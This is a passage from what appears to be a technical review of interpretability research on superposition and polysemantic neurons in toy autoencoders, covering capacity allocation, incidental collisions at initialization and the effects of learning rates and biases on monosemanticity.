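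From the definition of capacity, the squared overlap of feature $i$ with all the others is $|w_i|^4(1/C_i - 1)$. The loss therefore splits into one term per feature. With the best length for each direction, that term is

$$L_i(C_i) = \frac{2(\kappa-1)(1-C_i)\,v_i^2}{2 + (\kappa-3)C_i},$$

and its marginal benefit is

$$-\frac{dL_i}{dC_i} = \frac{2(\kappa-1)^2\, v_i^2}{\left(2 + (\kappa-3)C_i\right)^2}.$$

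Returns diminish when $\kappa > 3$, because the denominator grows with $C_i$, and increase when $\kappa < 3$, because the denominator then shrinks as $C_i$ grows. Returns are constant when $\kappa = 3$.

For two features of importance 1 in one dimension, the allocation with the lower loss depends on $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 5$, splitting the dimension evenly gives a total loss of 2.67, while dropping one feature gives 4. At $\kappa = 2$, splitting gives 1.33 and dropping gives 1. At $\kappa = 3$, both give 2.

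A sparse feature usually has high kurtosis. Suppose a feature is 0 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise equals $1/\sqrt p$ or $-1/\sqrt p$ with equal probability. Its variance is $p \times 1/p = 1$, so its kurtosis equals its fourth moment, $p \times 1/p^2 = 1/p$. Returns diminish when $1/p > 3$, so sharing can begin once the feature is active on less than a third of inputs.

This cutoff depends on the values the feature takes when it is active. If they are uniform on a symmetric interval, the kurtosis is $9/(5p)$ and the cutoff rises to $p = 0.6$. If they are Gaussian, the kurtosis is $3/p$, which exceeds 3 for every $p$ below 1. A feature that is always active can also have kurtosis above 3 if its distribution has heavy enough tails. In this model, sparsity matters only through its effect on kurtosis.

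### Which features share

For $\kappa > 3$, let $t$ be the lowest importance at which a feature gets a whole dimension. The optimal allocation drops features with importance below $2t/(\kappa-1)$. A feature between the two thresholds gets

$$C_i = \frac{(\kappa-1)v_i/t - 2}{\kappa-3}.$$

The capacities must add up to $m$, which determines $t$. For $\kappa < 3$, the $m$ most important features each get one dimension.

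Suppose a network has two dimensions for four features with importances 3, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and each feature takes the values 0 and $\pm 1/\sqrt p$ as above. At $p = 1/9$ the kurtosis is 9 and $t$ is 1.6, so features with importances between 0.4 and 1.6 share dimensions. At $p = 1/2$ the kurtosis is 2.

| Importance | Capacity when active on 1 in 9 inputs | Capacity when active on 1 in 2 inputs |
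|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

At $p = 1/9$, the two middle features both have a marginal benefit of 5.12. The most important feature has a marginal benefit of 18 even with a full dimension, and the least important has only 2.88 when it has no capacity. This shared allocation has a total loss of 3.71, compared with 5.84 if the network drops the feature of importance 0.8 and gives its share to the feature of importance 1.2. At $p = 1/2$, dropping that feature gives the lower loss, 0.73 compared with 1.32 for the shared allocation.

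Heavier tails widen the range of importances at which a feature shares dimensions, mostly at the lower end. In a network with six features and three neurons, where five features have importance 1, the sixth has fractional capacity at $\kappa = 9$ if its importance is between about 0.36 and 1.82. As $\kappa$ grows, the lower limit approaches zero, but the upper limit never exceeds 2.5. A feature at least 2.5 times as important as the others therefore always gets its own dimension in this network, however rare it is.

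### Other networks follow the rule less neatly

Scherlis and colleagues also trained their network with ReLU or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) in place of the squares, and found the same overall pattern. As a feature's importance rose, its capacity jumped from zero to a full dimension when sparsity was mild, but passed through a range of fractional values when sparsity was greater.

In the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*, by contrast, a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of importance and sparsity, which suggests that pairs of features were stored in opposite directions. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could also remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, likely because a partner in the opposite direction causes little interference when the two are rarely active together. The claim that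 sufficiently important features get a dimension to themselves therefore does not hold for every network.

The two networks also differ in how many features a neuron would mix. Opposite pairs form small blocks, so some rotation of the layer makes each neuron respond to only two features. In the quadratic network, all the features that share capacity belong to one large block, and each affects many neurons under any rotation.

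Identical features need not receive equal capacities either. In the quadratic network with $\kappa > 3$, the optimum gives each of $n$ identical features $m/n$ of a dimension. But in *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained ReLU autoencoders on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average, and found that small networks represented some features and gave the rest almost no representation. These networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, so the represented features overlapped. The networks represented all the features only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

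The allocation rule would produce such a split if returns increased at first and diminished later, so that a tiny share of a dimension was not worth having. Guo and colleagues explain the split similarly, by comparing a feature's loss when the network represents it with its loss when the network drops it. When they made some features more frequent than others, the more frequent ones were more likely to have a direction and took up more space.

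### When the optimum requires sharing

In the quadratic network, sharing is usually necessary for the lowest loss when capacity is short and $\kappa > 3$. In the four-feature example, the minimum loss at $p = 1/9$ is 3.71, and no network of the same width can reach it without overlapping features. Dropping two features gives a loss of 5.84, so sharing is unnecessary if that loss is acceptable.

Even with $\kappa > 3$ and too few dimensions, the optimum has no sharing when the $m$-th most important feature is at least $(\kappa-1)/2$ times as important as the next one. At $\kappa = 3$, with equally important features, every division that uses the full capacity gives the same loss, so sharing is possible but incidental.

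A proof for a different network supports the link between extreme sparsity and necessary sharing. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, study autoencoders that raise each output to an odd power $q$, such as a cube, with more than $m^q$ equally important features. Compared with always outputting zero, perpendicular directions reduce the squared error by at most order $pm$, while overlapping directions can reduce it by order $pm^q$ if $p$ is below about $m^{-q}$. For cubes and a width of 10, these reductions are $10p$ and $1{,}000p$, up to constant factors, when features are active on fewer than about one input in a thousand. With a linear output, overlap again gives no such advantage.

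If the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, the quadratic network can give every feature a capacity of 1 and set each squared length to $v_i$, which brings the loss to zero. Any overlap would add a positive interference term, so the theory predicts no superposition. Neurons can still be polysemantic, because rotating this layer leaves the output unchanged.

Lecomte and colleagues nevertheless found features sharing neurons in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Competition for capacity cannot explain that sharing, so it must come from something this analysis leaves out, such as a penalty in the objective or the network's initial weights.

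### Limits of the analysis

The formula for the loss assumes independent features, for which interference is pure error. But if two features always take the same value, the network can store both in the same direction and recover each by halving the sum. Neither loses any information, even though each has a capacity of only 1/2. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies imperfectly correlated features arranged so that interference reinforces the signal.

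Training may not reach the best allocation identified by this analysis. Suppose that two features with importances 1 and 1.5 compete for one dimension at $\kappa = 2$. Giving the dimension to the more important feature leaves a loss of 1, and giving it to the other leaves 2.25. But a network with the worse allocation cannot improve by small steps. If it gives the missing feature a small weight $\varepsilon$, the error on that feature falls by about $3\varepsilon^2$ while interference adds $4\varepsilon^2$. Gradient descent would stay at this allocation if it reached it, so the initial weights can determine which feature the network represents.

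Outside toy models, competition for capacity has so far been used mainly to interpret results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses it to explain why dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half in small networks trained on several parity tasks, with a weaker effect in wider networks. The paper proposes that storing each feature redundantly uses up capacity, which forces the network to discard less essential features.

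The allocation rule also suggests that changing the loss so that returns to capacity increase could prevent sharing. When a reader proposed this in an online discussion of the paper, the researchers agreed that increasing returns favor monosemantic neurons. But they had no definition of capacity that works across architectures and losses, so they did not know how to write a penalty that would produce increasing returns. Writing one would also require knowing what the features are, which is easy with synthetic data and much harder in a real network.

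The reader then suggested searching for one problematic feature at a time and adjusting the loss for that feature alone. The researchers encouraged trying this, but warned that the search might settle on a mixture of features, since a mixture can have a higher marginal benefit than any real feature. They thought that changing a language model's architecture might also reduce polysemanticity, but could make the model perform worse. The four-feature example shows why performance could drop, since at $p = 1/9$ ruling out shared dimensions leaves the feature of importance 0.8 unrepresented and raises the loss from 3.71 to 5.84.

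## Features that collide at random initialization

The allocation rule in the previous section predicts that features will not overlap once a layer has a dimension for each of them. *Incidental polysemanticity*, which Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman, Trevor Chow and Rylan Schaeffer posted in November 2023, describes a small network that contradicts this prediction. Training regularly puts two features on one neuron while leaving other neurons unused. Lecomte and colleagues reported in a workshop paper the following year that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

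### The model

The network is an autoencoder much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has $n$ inputs, one per feature, and $m \geq n$ hidden neurons, and it uses the same weights to encode and to decode:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(WW^\top x).$$

Row $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$, and the entry $W_{ik}$ connects feature $i$ to neuron $k$. The network has no biases. Only the output passes through a ReLU, so the hidden neurons are linear and can take negative values. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1.

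When feature $i$ is on, the hidden activations are simply $W_i$, and output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$. Perfect reconstruction therefore requires $|W_i|^2 = 1$ for every feature and $W_i \cdot W_j \leq 0$ for every pair. The objective also includes an L1 penalty, which charges $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ \big(1 - |W_i|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |W_{ik}| \Big].$$

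One way to reconstruct every input is to give each feature its own neuron, with weight 1. Another is to put two features on the same neuron with weights $1$ and $-1$, where the output ReLU removes the interference, as in the earlier code for two features in one dimension. A neuron can hold at most two features this way, because two of any three would have weights with the same sign.

Gradient descent changes the direction of feature $i$ by

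$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = \underbrace{(1 - |W_i|^2)\,W_i}_{\text{feature benefit}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)\,W_j}_{\text{interference}} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(W_i)}_{\text{regularization}}.$$

This omits a factor of 4 on the first two terms, which only rescales $\lambda$ and the unit of time. The feature benefit lengthens $W_i$ until it reaches length 1. Interference pushes $W_i$ away from other directions less than 90 degrees from it, and regularization pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with equal force.

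### How one weight comes to carry a feature

The initial weights are independent normal draws with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt m$, so every feature starts out weakly connected to every neuron. Gradient descent amplifies such accidental connections. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) proves this for $d$-dimensional data with four cluster means, where correlations between neurons and cluster means start at order $1/\sqrt d$ and grow strong. The L1 penalty then makes the weights of each feature compete.

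Without interference, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = (1 - |W_i|^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda = (1 - |W_i|^2)\big(|W_{ik}| - \theta_i\big), \qquad \theta_i = \frac{\lambda}{1 - |W_i|^2}.$$

The feature benefit is proportional to the weight, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above the threshold $\theta_i$ therefore grow, and weights below it shrink to zero, where they stay because a zero weight has no feature benefit. The penalty must be well below $1/\sqrt m$, or it would push every weight to zero at the start.

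As the larger weights grow, $|W_i|^2$ approaches 1 and the threshold rises. The length of $W_i$ soon settles where growth and penalty balance, which is where $(1 - |W_i|^2)\,|W_i|^2 \approx \lambda \sum_k |W_{ik}|$. Putting this into the formula for the threshold gives

$$\theta_i \approx \frac{\sum_k W_{ik}^2}{\sum_k |W_{ik}|}.$$

This is an average of the surviving weights, each counted in proportion to its size, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. The smallest weight keeps shrinking and the largest keeps growing until only one is left.

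For example, take a feature with three weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. The squared length is 0.77, so the threshold is $0.1/0.23 \approx 0.43$, and at first only the smallest weight shrinks. The threshold soon rises above the middle weight too. By the time the smallest weight reaches zero, the other two are about 0.83 and 0.41, and the threshold is nearly 0.7. The middle weight then falls to zero, and the largest settles at about 0.95, slightly below 1 because of the penalty.

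The gaps between a feature's surviving weights all grow at the same rate, $1 - |W_i|^2$, so the order of the weights never changes. Without interference, the feature therefore ends up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest.

The competition slows as fewer weights remain. When $m'$ weights of similar size are left and their total length is near 1, each weight is about $1/\sqrt{m'}$ and the gaps between them grow at a rate of about $\lambda\sqrt{m'}$. Weights start to drop out at a time of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt m)$. After that, about $1/(\lambda t)^2$ weights are left at time $t$, and only one remains at a time of order $1/\lambda$. The researchers simulated this process with $m = 100{,}000$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. With these values and the unknown constants set to 1, the formula gives about 100 surviving weights at $t = 10{,}000$ and one at $t = 100{,}000$.

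### Benign and malign collisions

Interference is fairly weak at the start if the layer is wide. The inner product of two random directions has a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt m$, so $n$ features together produce interference of order $n/m$, while the feature benefit has constant size. These are only orders of magnitude. With the simulation's initial standard deviation of $0.9/\sqrt m$, the pull of interference along $W_i$ is about $0.33\,n/m$ and that of the feature benefit is about 0.15, so interference is weaker only if $m$ is more than about twice $n$. But interference also fades by itself, because it makes positive inner products decay exponentially.

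It becomes important again later, when each feature has few weights left. Suppose neuron $k$ is the only neuron on which features $i$ and $j$ both have nonzero weights. Then $W_i \cdot W_j = W_{ik}W_{jk}$, and the outcome depends on the signs of these two weights.

If the signs differ, the product is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so nothing pushes the two features apart and both can stay on the neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision.

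If the signs agree, the collision is malign. Each feature activates the other's output, which pushes both weights toward zero, $W_{ik}$ with strength $|W_{ik}|W_{jk}^2$ and $W_{jk}$ with strength $|W_{jk}|W_{ik}^2$. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the larger shrinks by 0.045 per unit of time and the smaller by 0.075, so the smaller usually reaches zero first, and sometimes both reach zero. A feature that loses a weight becomes shorter, which lowers its threshold, so its weights on other neurons can grow again if they have not yet reached zero.

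The researchers proved results about the competition among one feature's weights but had only an informal argument for how this competition combines with interference. In particular, they could not predict how often a feature's largest initial weight stays the largest. With 4,096 neurons, the largest of a feature's initial weights typically exceeds the second largest by only about 7 per cent, so a malign collision could easily change which weight ends up largest.

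### Counting the shared neurons

If each feature ends up where its initial weight was largest, the expected number of shared neurons follows from symmetry. Two features have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and the signs differ half of the time. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of benign collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

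For 256 features, the formula gives the following values.

| Neurons | Neurons with two features | Neurons with one feature | Idle neurons | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 224 | 784 | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 248 | 3,844 | 3% |

The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to $1/m$, as predicted, and the predicted constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. All the final weights were 0 or close to $1$ or $-1$, so it was clear which features each neuron represented.

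It is a little surprising that the formula works when $m = n$. About one neuron in twelve would then have the largest initial weight of three or more features, and it cannot keep them all. A different count explains why the result hardly changes. Each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so the layer has $2m$ places. If malign collisions ensure that no two features keep the same place, and the features that lose move to random free places, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is

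$$m \cdot \frac{n(n-1)}{2m(2m-1)} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2(2m-1)},$$

which is 63.9 for 256 features and 256 neurons.

Any process that distributes the features at random over the available places would produce about the same number of shared neurons. The match is therefore good evidence that chance decides which features share a neuron, but not that a feature usually ends up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest. One could test that directly by comparing each feature's final neuron with its initial weights, or by starting training from weights in which no two features have their largest weight on the same neuron.

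A layer must be very wide to eliminate every benign collision. The expected number falls below 1 only when $m$ exceeds $n^2/4$, or 16,384 neurons for 256 features, and at that width the chance of having none is only about 37 per cent. The chance rises to about 78 per cent at $m = n^2$, and reaching 95 per cent takes nearly $5n^2$ neurons, or about 320,000 for 256 features. Benign collisions become uncommon at much smaller widths, however. A feature's chance of sharing its neuron in this way is about $n/2m$, so with ten times as many neurons as features, only about 5 per cent of features share.

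The two features in a benign collision point in exactly opposite directions, so they overlap as much as two features can. In the terms of the previous section, each has a capacity of 1/2, even though whole dimensions are unused. With 256 features and 256 neurons, about 192 neurons are in use, and the features have a total capacity of about 192 out of a possible 256. The arrangement also meets both of Shi and colleagues' conditions for superposition, at least on the training inputs. They note that showing that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions requires counting more than $m$ recoverable features, and labels on polysemantic neurons don't provide that count.

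### Features that occur together

Each training input in this model contains a single feature, whereas a real text can be in French and also mention a dog. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* guessed that the result depends heavily on this choice. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if each feature were on independently with a probability that was not too small. With frequent enough features and long enough training, the commenter expected it would probably fall to zero.

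The researchers agreed that the result would be sensitive to co-occurrence. But they considered the assumption fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, and they expected the competition among weights to dominate most of the time. They agreed that this would be good to test. The commenter considered their hypothesis plausible but wished the model had a parameter for how often features co-occur.

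Benign collisions increase the loss when both features are on, because their opposite weights cancel, as with two features in one dimension. If the features are independent and each is on with probability $p$, this adds $2p^2$ to the average loss. Two separate neurons would avoid that error.

Training may not reach a lower-loss solution even when one exists. Suppose that a benign collision between features $i$ and $j$ is complete, and give feature $i$ a small weight $\varepsilon$ on an idle neuron. On inputs with both features, output $i$ rises from 0 to $\varepsilon^2$, which reduces the squared error by about $2\varepsilon^2$. But the penalty increases by $\lambda\varepsilon$ on every input that contains feature $i$. If feature $j$ is present on a fraction $c$ of those inputs, the change raises the loss unless $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $\lambda/(2c)$. A weight that starts at exactly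 zero therefore stays at zero, and longer training alone would not separate the features, at least when they co-occur rarely.

Co-occurrence probably has more influence earlier, while both features still have weights on several neurons. When both features are active, their opposite weights partly cancel on the shared neuron but not on the others, so gradient descent strengthens the unshared weights relative to the shared one. The speed of the L1 competition is proportional to $\lambda$, so when $\lambda$ is small the competition is slow and even rare co-occurrence might decide the outcome. The researchers' expectation would then be less likely to hold for weak penalties than for strong ones. An experiment would have to vary both the frequency of co-occurrence and the strength of the penalty.

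The effect also depends on how features share a neuron. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* found that frequent co-occurrence causes features to mix in sparse autoencoders. There, both features push the shared unit in the same direction, whereas in a benign collision they push it in opposite directions, so co-occurrence destroys the information the neuron carries.

### Why the model needs a penalty

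The same commenter asked why the L1 penalty was necessary. Benign collisions don't increase the loss in this model with or without the penalty, so removing it should lead to even more mixing, with every neuron responding to many features.

The researchers agreed that without the penalty every hidden neuron would have nonzero weights for every feature. But the hidden layer is linear, so it would have no privileged basis, and the number of features on one neuron would mean little. Perfect reconstruction would require only that feature directions have length 1 and are at least 90 degrees apart. The commenter accepted this answer.

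Another commenter, Pavan Katta, asked whether the features were aligned well enough with the neurons for the result to count, and suggested a test with a nonlinear hidden layer and more neurons than features. The researchers replied that the penalty was strong enough to align the features completely with the neurons, as the final weights showed.

That answers the question for this model, but it is unclear how far the result applies to other networks. The researchers write that L1 regularization is not very common and is not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. Nonlinear activation functions and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, are more common reasons, but it is not obvious that they also reduce each feature to a single neuron.

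### Hidden neurons with a ReLU

A ReLU on the hidden layer would rule out benign collisions of the kind described above. A neuron that responds to French with weight 1 and to dogs with weight $-1$ would output 0 for a text that mentions a dog, as it would for a text with neither feature. The network would need either to give both features positive weights, which makes the collision malign, or to add a bias that keeps the neuron's input positive.

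If training penalizes activity, the bias increases the penalty. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) compares one non-negative neuron that mixes two sources with two neurons that code one source each. Separate neurons need biases $b'$ and $b''$ to stay non-negative. If the mixed neuron needs their sum, it always uses more energy, because $(b' + b'')^2 > b'^2 + b''^2$. The difference is larger in the collision model, where separate neurons need no bias. With 256 equally frequent features, two separate neurons have a combined average activation of 1/128. A shared neuron would need a bias of 1 and would have an average activation of 1, 128 times as much.

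*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features might also share a neuron harmlessly if they activate it in the same direction but never appear in the same context, since later layers could use the context to tell them apart. This would work with ReLU neurons, but the formula $n^2/4m$ might not apply, because it assumes that exactly the pairs with opposite signs survive.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) show that ReLU neurons can become polysemantic even without a shortage of neurons. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output to decide whether both inputs were on in at least one of eight pairs. Each training example had between two and six inputs on at once, and the loss was cross-entropy with no L1 penalty. Eight neurons could have detected one pair each, but the trained network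 used a different set of neurons for each pair. These sets overlapped, and one neuron responded to four of the eight pairs.

A separated solution was available. Neuron $c$ can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$ for its pair, which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, and a ninth neuron can have a constant activation of 1. With output weights of $2s$ for the eight detectors and $-s$ for the constant neuron, the output is at least $s$ when some pair is complete and $-s$ when none is. Increasing $s$ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and seven neurons are unused.

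Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than separated ones, and so probably more local minima where it can get stuck. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs evidence or proof. As in the collision account, chance selects one of many adequate solutions, but here each pair used several neurons rather than the one that won a competition. The task is also unusually tolerant of mixing, because the network has to report only whether some pair is complete, not which one. A neuron that responds to four pairs can therefore contribute directly to the answer.

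In other ReLU networks, random initialization seems to favor neurons that each specialize in one feature. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, for inputs of dimension $d$, if the width is at least $d^{1.01}$, some neurons start with an unusually high correlation with exactly one feature. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) studies data that fall into $K$ clusters, each with its own direction that predicts the target. It proves that, with very small initial weights, every hidden neuron aligns with a single cluster early in training. States in which a neuron mixes clusters are unstable, and each neuron's cluster is independent and uniformly random.

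Here each neuron ends up with one random cluster, whereas in the collision model each feature ends up on one random neuron. No neuron has two clusters, so the only risk is that some cluster gets no neuron. A width of $K\log(K/\eta)$ keeps the probability of that below $\eta$. For 25 clusters and a risk of 1 per cent, 196 neurons are enough. In the collision model, 25 features in a layer of 196 neurons would still have about an even chance of at least one shared neuron.

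Trained networks only partly matched the theorem. With 4,096 ReLU neurons and 25 clusters, about 16 per cent of the active neurons aligned closely with one cluster, compared with none when Abedsoltan and colleagues randomized the weight directions. For about two thirds of these aligned neurons, more than half of the squared activation came from their own cluster, so roughly one active neuron in ten passed both tests. In another data set with 50 clusters, about 22 per cent aligned, and almost all of those responded mainly to their own cluster. Most neurons did not specialize as the theorem describes, even though the layer had at least 80 neurons per cluster, but a neuron that fails the alignment test is not necessarily polysemantic. The theorem covers only the early phase of training in an idealized case, and its data resemble those of the collision model in that each input belongs to a single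 cluster.

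## Equal-loss solutions with and without polysemantic neurons

The collision model shows that training can put two features on one neuron even when each could have had its own. A year earlier, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks of the same design to almost the same loss but with very different numbers of polysemantic neurons. They changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, or the initial biases.

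### Compressed inputs and ample neurons

The data have 512 features. Each is usually 0 and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. In the main experiments a feature is active on one input in 64, so an input has eight active features on average. The network does not receive the 512 strengths $f$ directly. A fixed random matrix $P$ first compresses them into 64 numbers, from which the network computes

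$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(L_1 P f + b), \qquad y = L_2 h.$$

The input has one dimension for every eight features, so features overlap there. The hidden layer $h$ usually has 1,024 neurons, two for each feature, so a shortage of neurons can't explain polysemanticity in this layer, though the compressed input still might.

The main task is to recover all 512 features. In a second task, the network has to output a different random compression of the same features. In a third, features can also be negative, and the network has to output their absolute values.

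Since the researchers defined the features themselves, they could switch on one at a time at full strength and record each neuron's response. If $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is on, the neuron's monosemanticity ratio is its largest activation divided by the total over all features:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_j a_{ij}}.$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 1/2. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if $r_i > 0.999$. This threshold is strict, because a neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another scores 0.990 and doesn't count as monosemantic. Neither does a neuron that never fires, because it scores 0.

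### The same loss with different neurons

When the biases started near zero, how monosemantic the networks became depended heavily on the learning rate. At low rates, the networks had many polysemantic neurons, most of which fired for most of the 512 features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. The final losses were almost identical, though slightly lower for the more monosemantic networks. Every training batch contained newly generated inputs, so overfitting cannot explain the difference.

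Most of the sharing at low learning rates was incidental, because a network of the same width reached the same or a lower loss without it. Even in the best network, only half of the layer's neurons (513) were monosemantic. Some of the others had weights too small to contribute much, and the rest were polysemantic, responding to many features.

The pattern also held when some features were much more frequent than others, as some words are in a language. In those runs, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect the networks were still learning rare features, which take a long time to learn and hardly affect the loss.

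They also think, though without much confidence, that the polysemantic and monosemantic solutions lie in separate basins, so training cannot move from one to the other without passing through higher losses. If a path of constant loss connected the two solutions, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss settled. A direct test would measure the loss along paths between trained networks.

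Adler and colleagues proposed that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber separated ones. That may be why low learning rates led to polysemantic networks here, but the number of codes was not the only factor, since a higher learning rate was enough to produce a mostly separated code.

### Why negative biases favor separate neurons

In the trained networks, monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and polysemantic neurons had positive ones. The geometry of the input explains much of this difference. A neuron with zero bias fires for every feature whose direction in the 64-dimensional input lies on the positive side of a plane through the origin. It would fire for only one feature if the other 511 directions lay on the plane or on its negative side, but for random directions in 64 dimensions, the chance that any such plane exists is negligible. A monosemantic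 neuron therefore needs a bias negative enough to cancel its responses to all the other features.

A negative bias also helps with the task by suppressing interference. If a neuron's input weights match the direction of its feature, eight active features typically add an error of about 0.2 to its reading of that feature's strength. A weak reading is then more likely to come from interference than from the feature. In the networks that Jermyn and colleagues examined, monosemantic neurons did not activate until their feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When features were a quarter as frequent, which halves the typical interference, the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

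The researchers then used negative biases to steer training, starting them all near −1. These biases far outweighed the typical initial input to a neuron, which has a size of about 0.125, so no neuron fired and the gradient was zero. To let training begin, they added a small weight decay that slowly pulled the biases toward zero until some neurons fired. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a minimum of the original loss. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic even at very low learning rates, with about the same loss as before or slightly less.

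A plausible reason is that a neuron just below its threshold fires first on the inputs that excite it most. It then learns mainly from inputs that contain the feature it already matches best, whereas a neuron with zero bias learns from about half of the features at once. Networks trained on very rare features ended up more polysemantic, which is consistent with this explanation. They learned slowly, and their biases had mostly decayed before the loss began to fall. Slowing the decay made them more monosemantic again.

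In ReLU networks, 30 to 50 per cent of the neurons became monosemantic when the starting bias was below about $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the frequency of each feature. The exact value below that threshold mattered little, but the share dropped quickly for starting biases closer to zero. GELU networks needed a starting bias close to −1.

With an L1 penalty on the activations, the best network was about as monosemantic as one with negative starting biases, but had a slightly higher task loss. The penalty changes the objective, so it can make separated solutions better. Negative starting biases change only which of the original objective's minima training reaches, so they are better evidence that the path of training matters. The benign collisions that survived an L1 penalty in the previous section cannot occur here because the hidden layer has a ReLU.

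### The polysemantic neurons that remained

Even with negative starting biases, each network still had a group of polysemantic neurons with positive biases. There were 33 of these neurons with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. In the network that Jermyn and colleagues analyzed, they together acted almost like a linear map. As a feature's strength rose from 0 to 1, they raised its output by a further 0.09 to 0.16.

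This correction is useful because a weak reading may still come from a real feature, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. The correction is also about the expected size. A linear map from 64 inputs has rank at most 64, and the best rank-64 approximation to a perfect copy of 512 features returns an average of 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature's strength. This rank limit also explains why about 64 neurons were enough, although the researchers do not know why there were always slightly more.

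A wider layer would not remove this kind of sharing. A monosemantic neuron needs a negative bias, so it outputs zero when its feature is faint. The output layer has no bias, so when a faint feature appears alone, any output above zero must come from neurons that also fire for other features. If the lowest loss requires such outputs, as the researchers' explanation implies, the compression of the input makes some polysemantic neurons necessary at any width.

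### Where the losses differ

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons, comparing zero and negative starting biases at each width. With 16 to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher losses. With more than 512 neurons, which is more than one per feature, they had lower losses.

They suggest, again weakly, that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. The results for 256 to 512 neurons fit this view, since some of the extra sharing there seems to have lowered the loss. This view does not explain why networks with 1,024 neurons stayed polysemantic without any reduction in loss. The paper also claims that networks with fewer neurons than features can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, but in its own comparison, the more monosemantic networks with 256 to 512 neurons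 have a slightly higher loss.

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but beyond 512 neurons the loss hardly improved, while each extra neuron required more computation. The researchers tried to save computation by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computation. When a reader asked online whether real networks have more neurons than features, the researchers said they expected more features than neurons, though it might be possible to build networks with more neurons than important features. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites conflicting studies on whether monosemanticity helps or hurts performance and calls the question unsettled.

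The share of monosemantic neurons also depended on how many features were active at once. It peaked when about 16 of the 512 features were active on a typical input, then fell smoothly. Once about 64 were active, as many as the input had dimensions, most features no longer had a monosemantic neuron. At about 128, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. No network can recover that many active features exactly from 64 numbers, and the trained networks switched to a highly polysemantic way of estimating them.

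In the absolute-value task, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses, so the polysemantic ones had settled in worse solutions of the same width. This is even stronger evidence of incidental sharing than equal losses would be. Networks trained on this task were also harder to steer. A starting bias of −1 worked reliably only with a high learning rate or slow decay, perhaps because the task takes longer to learn and the biases rise too far in the meantime.

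### How step size and starting point affect the outcome

Jermyn and colleagues do not explain why higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons. A possible reason is that training with larger steps makes activations sparser. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers without any explicit penalty. After training with small steps, 50 to 60 per cent of the neurons in a late layer were typically active on an image, compared with 10 to 20 per cent after training with large steps, counting neurons with nearly identical activations as one.

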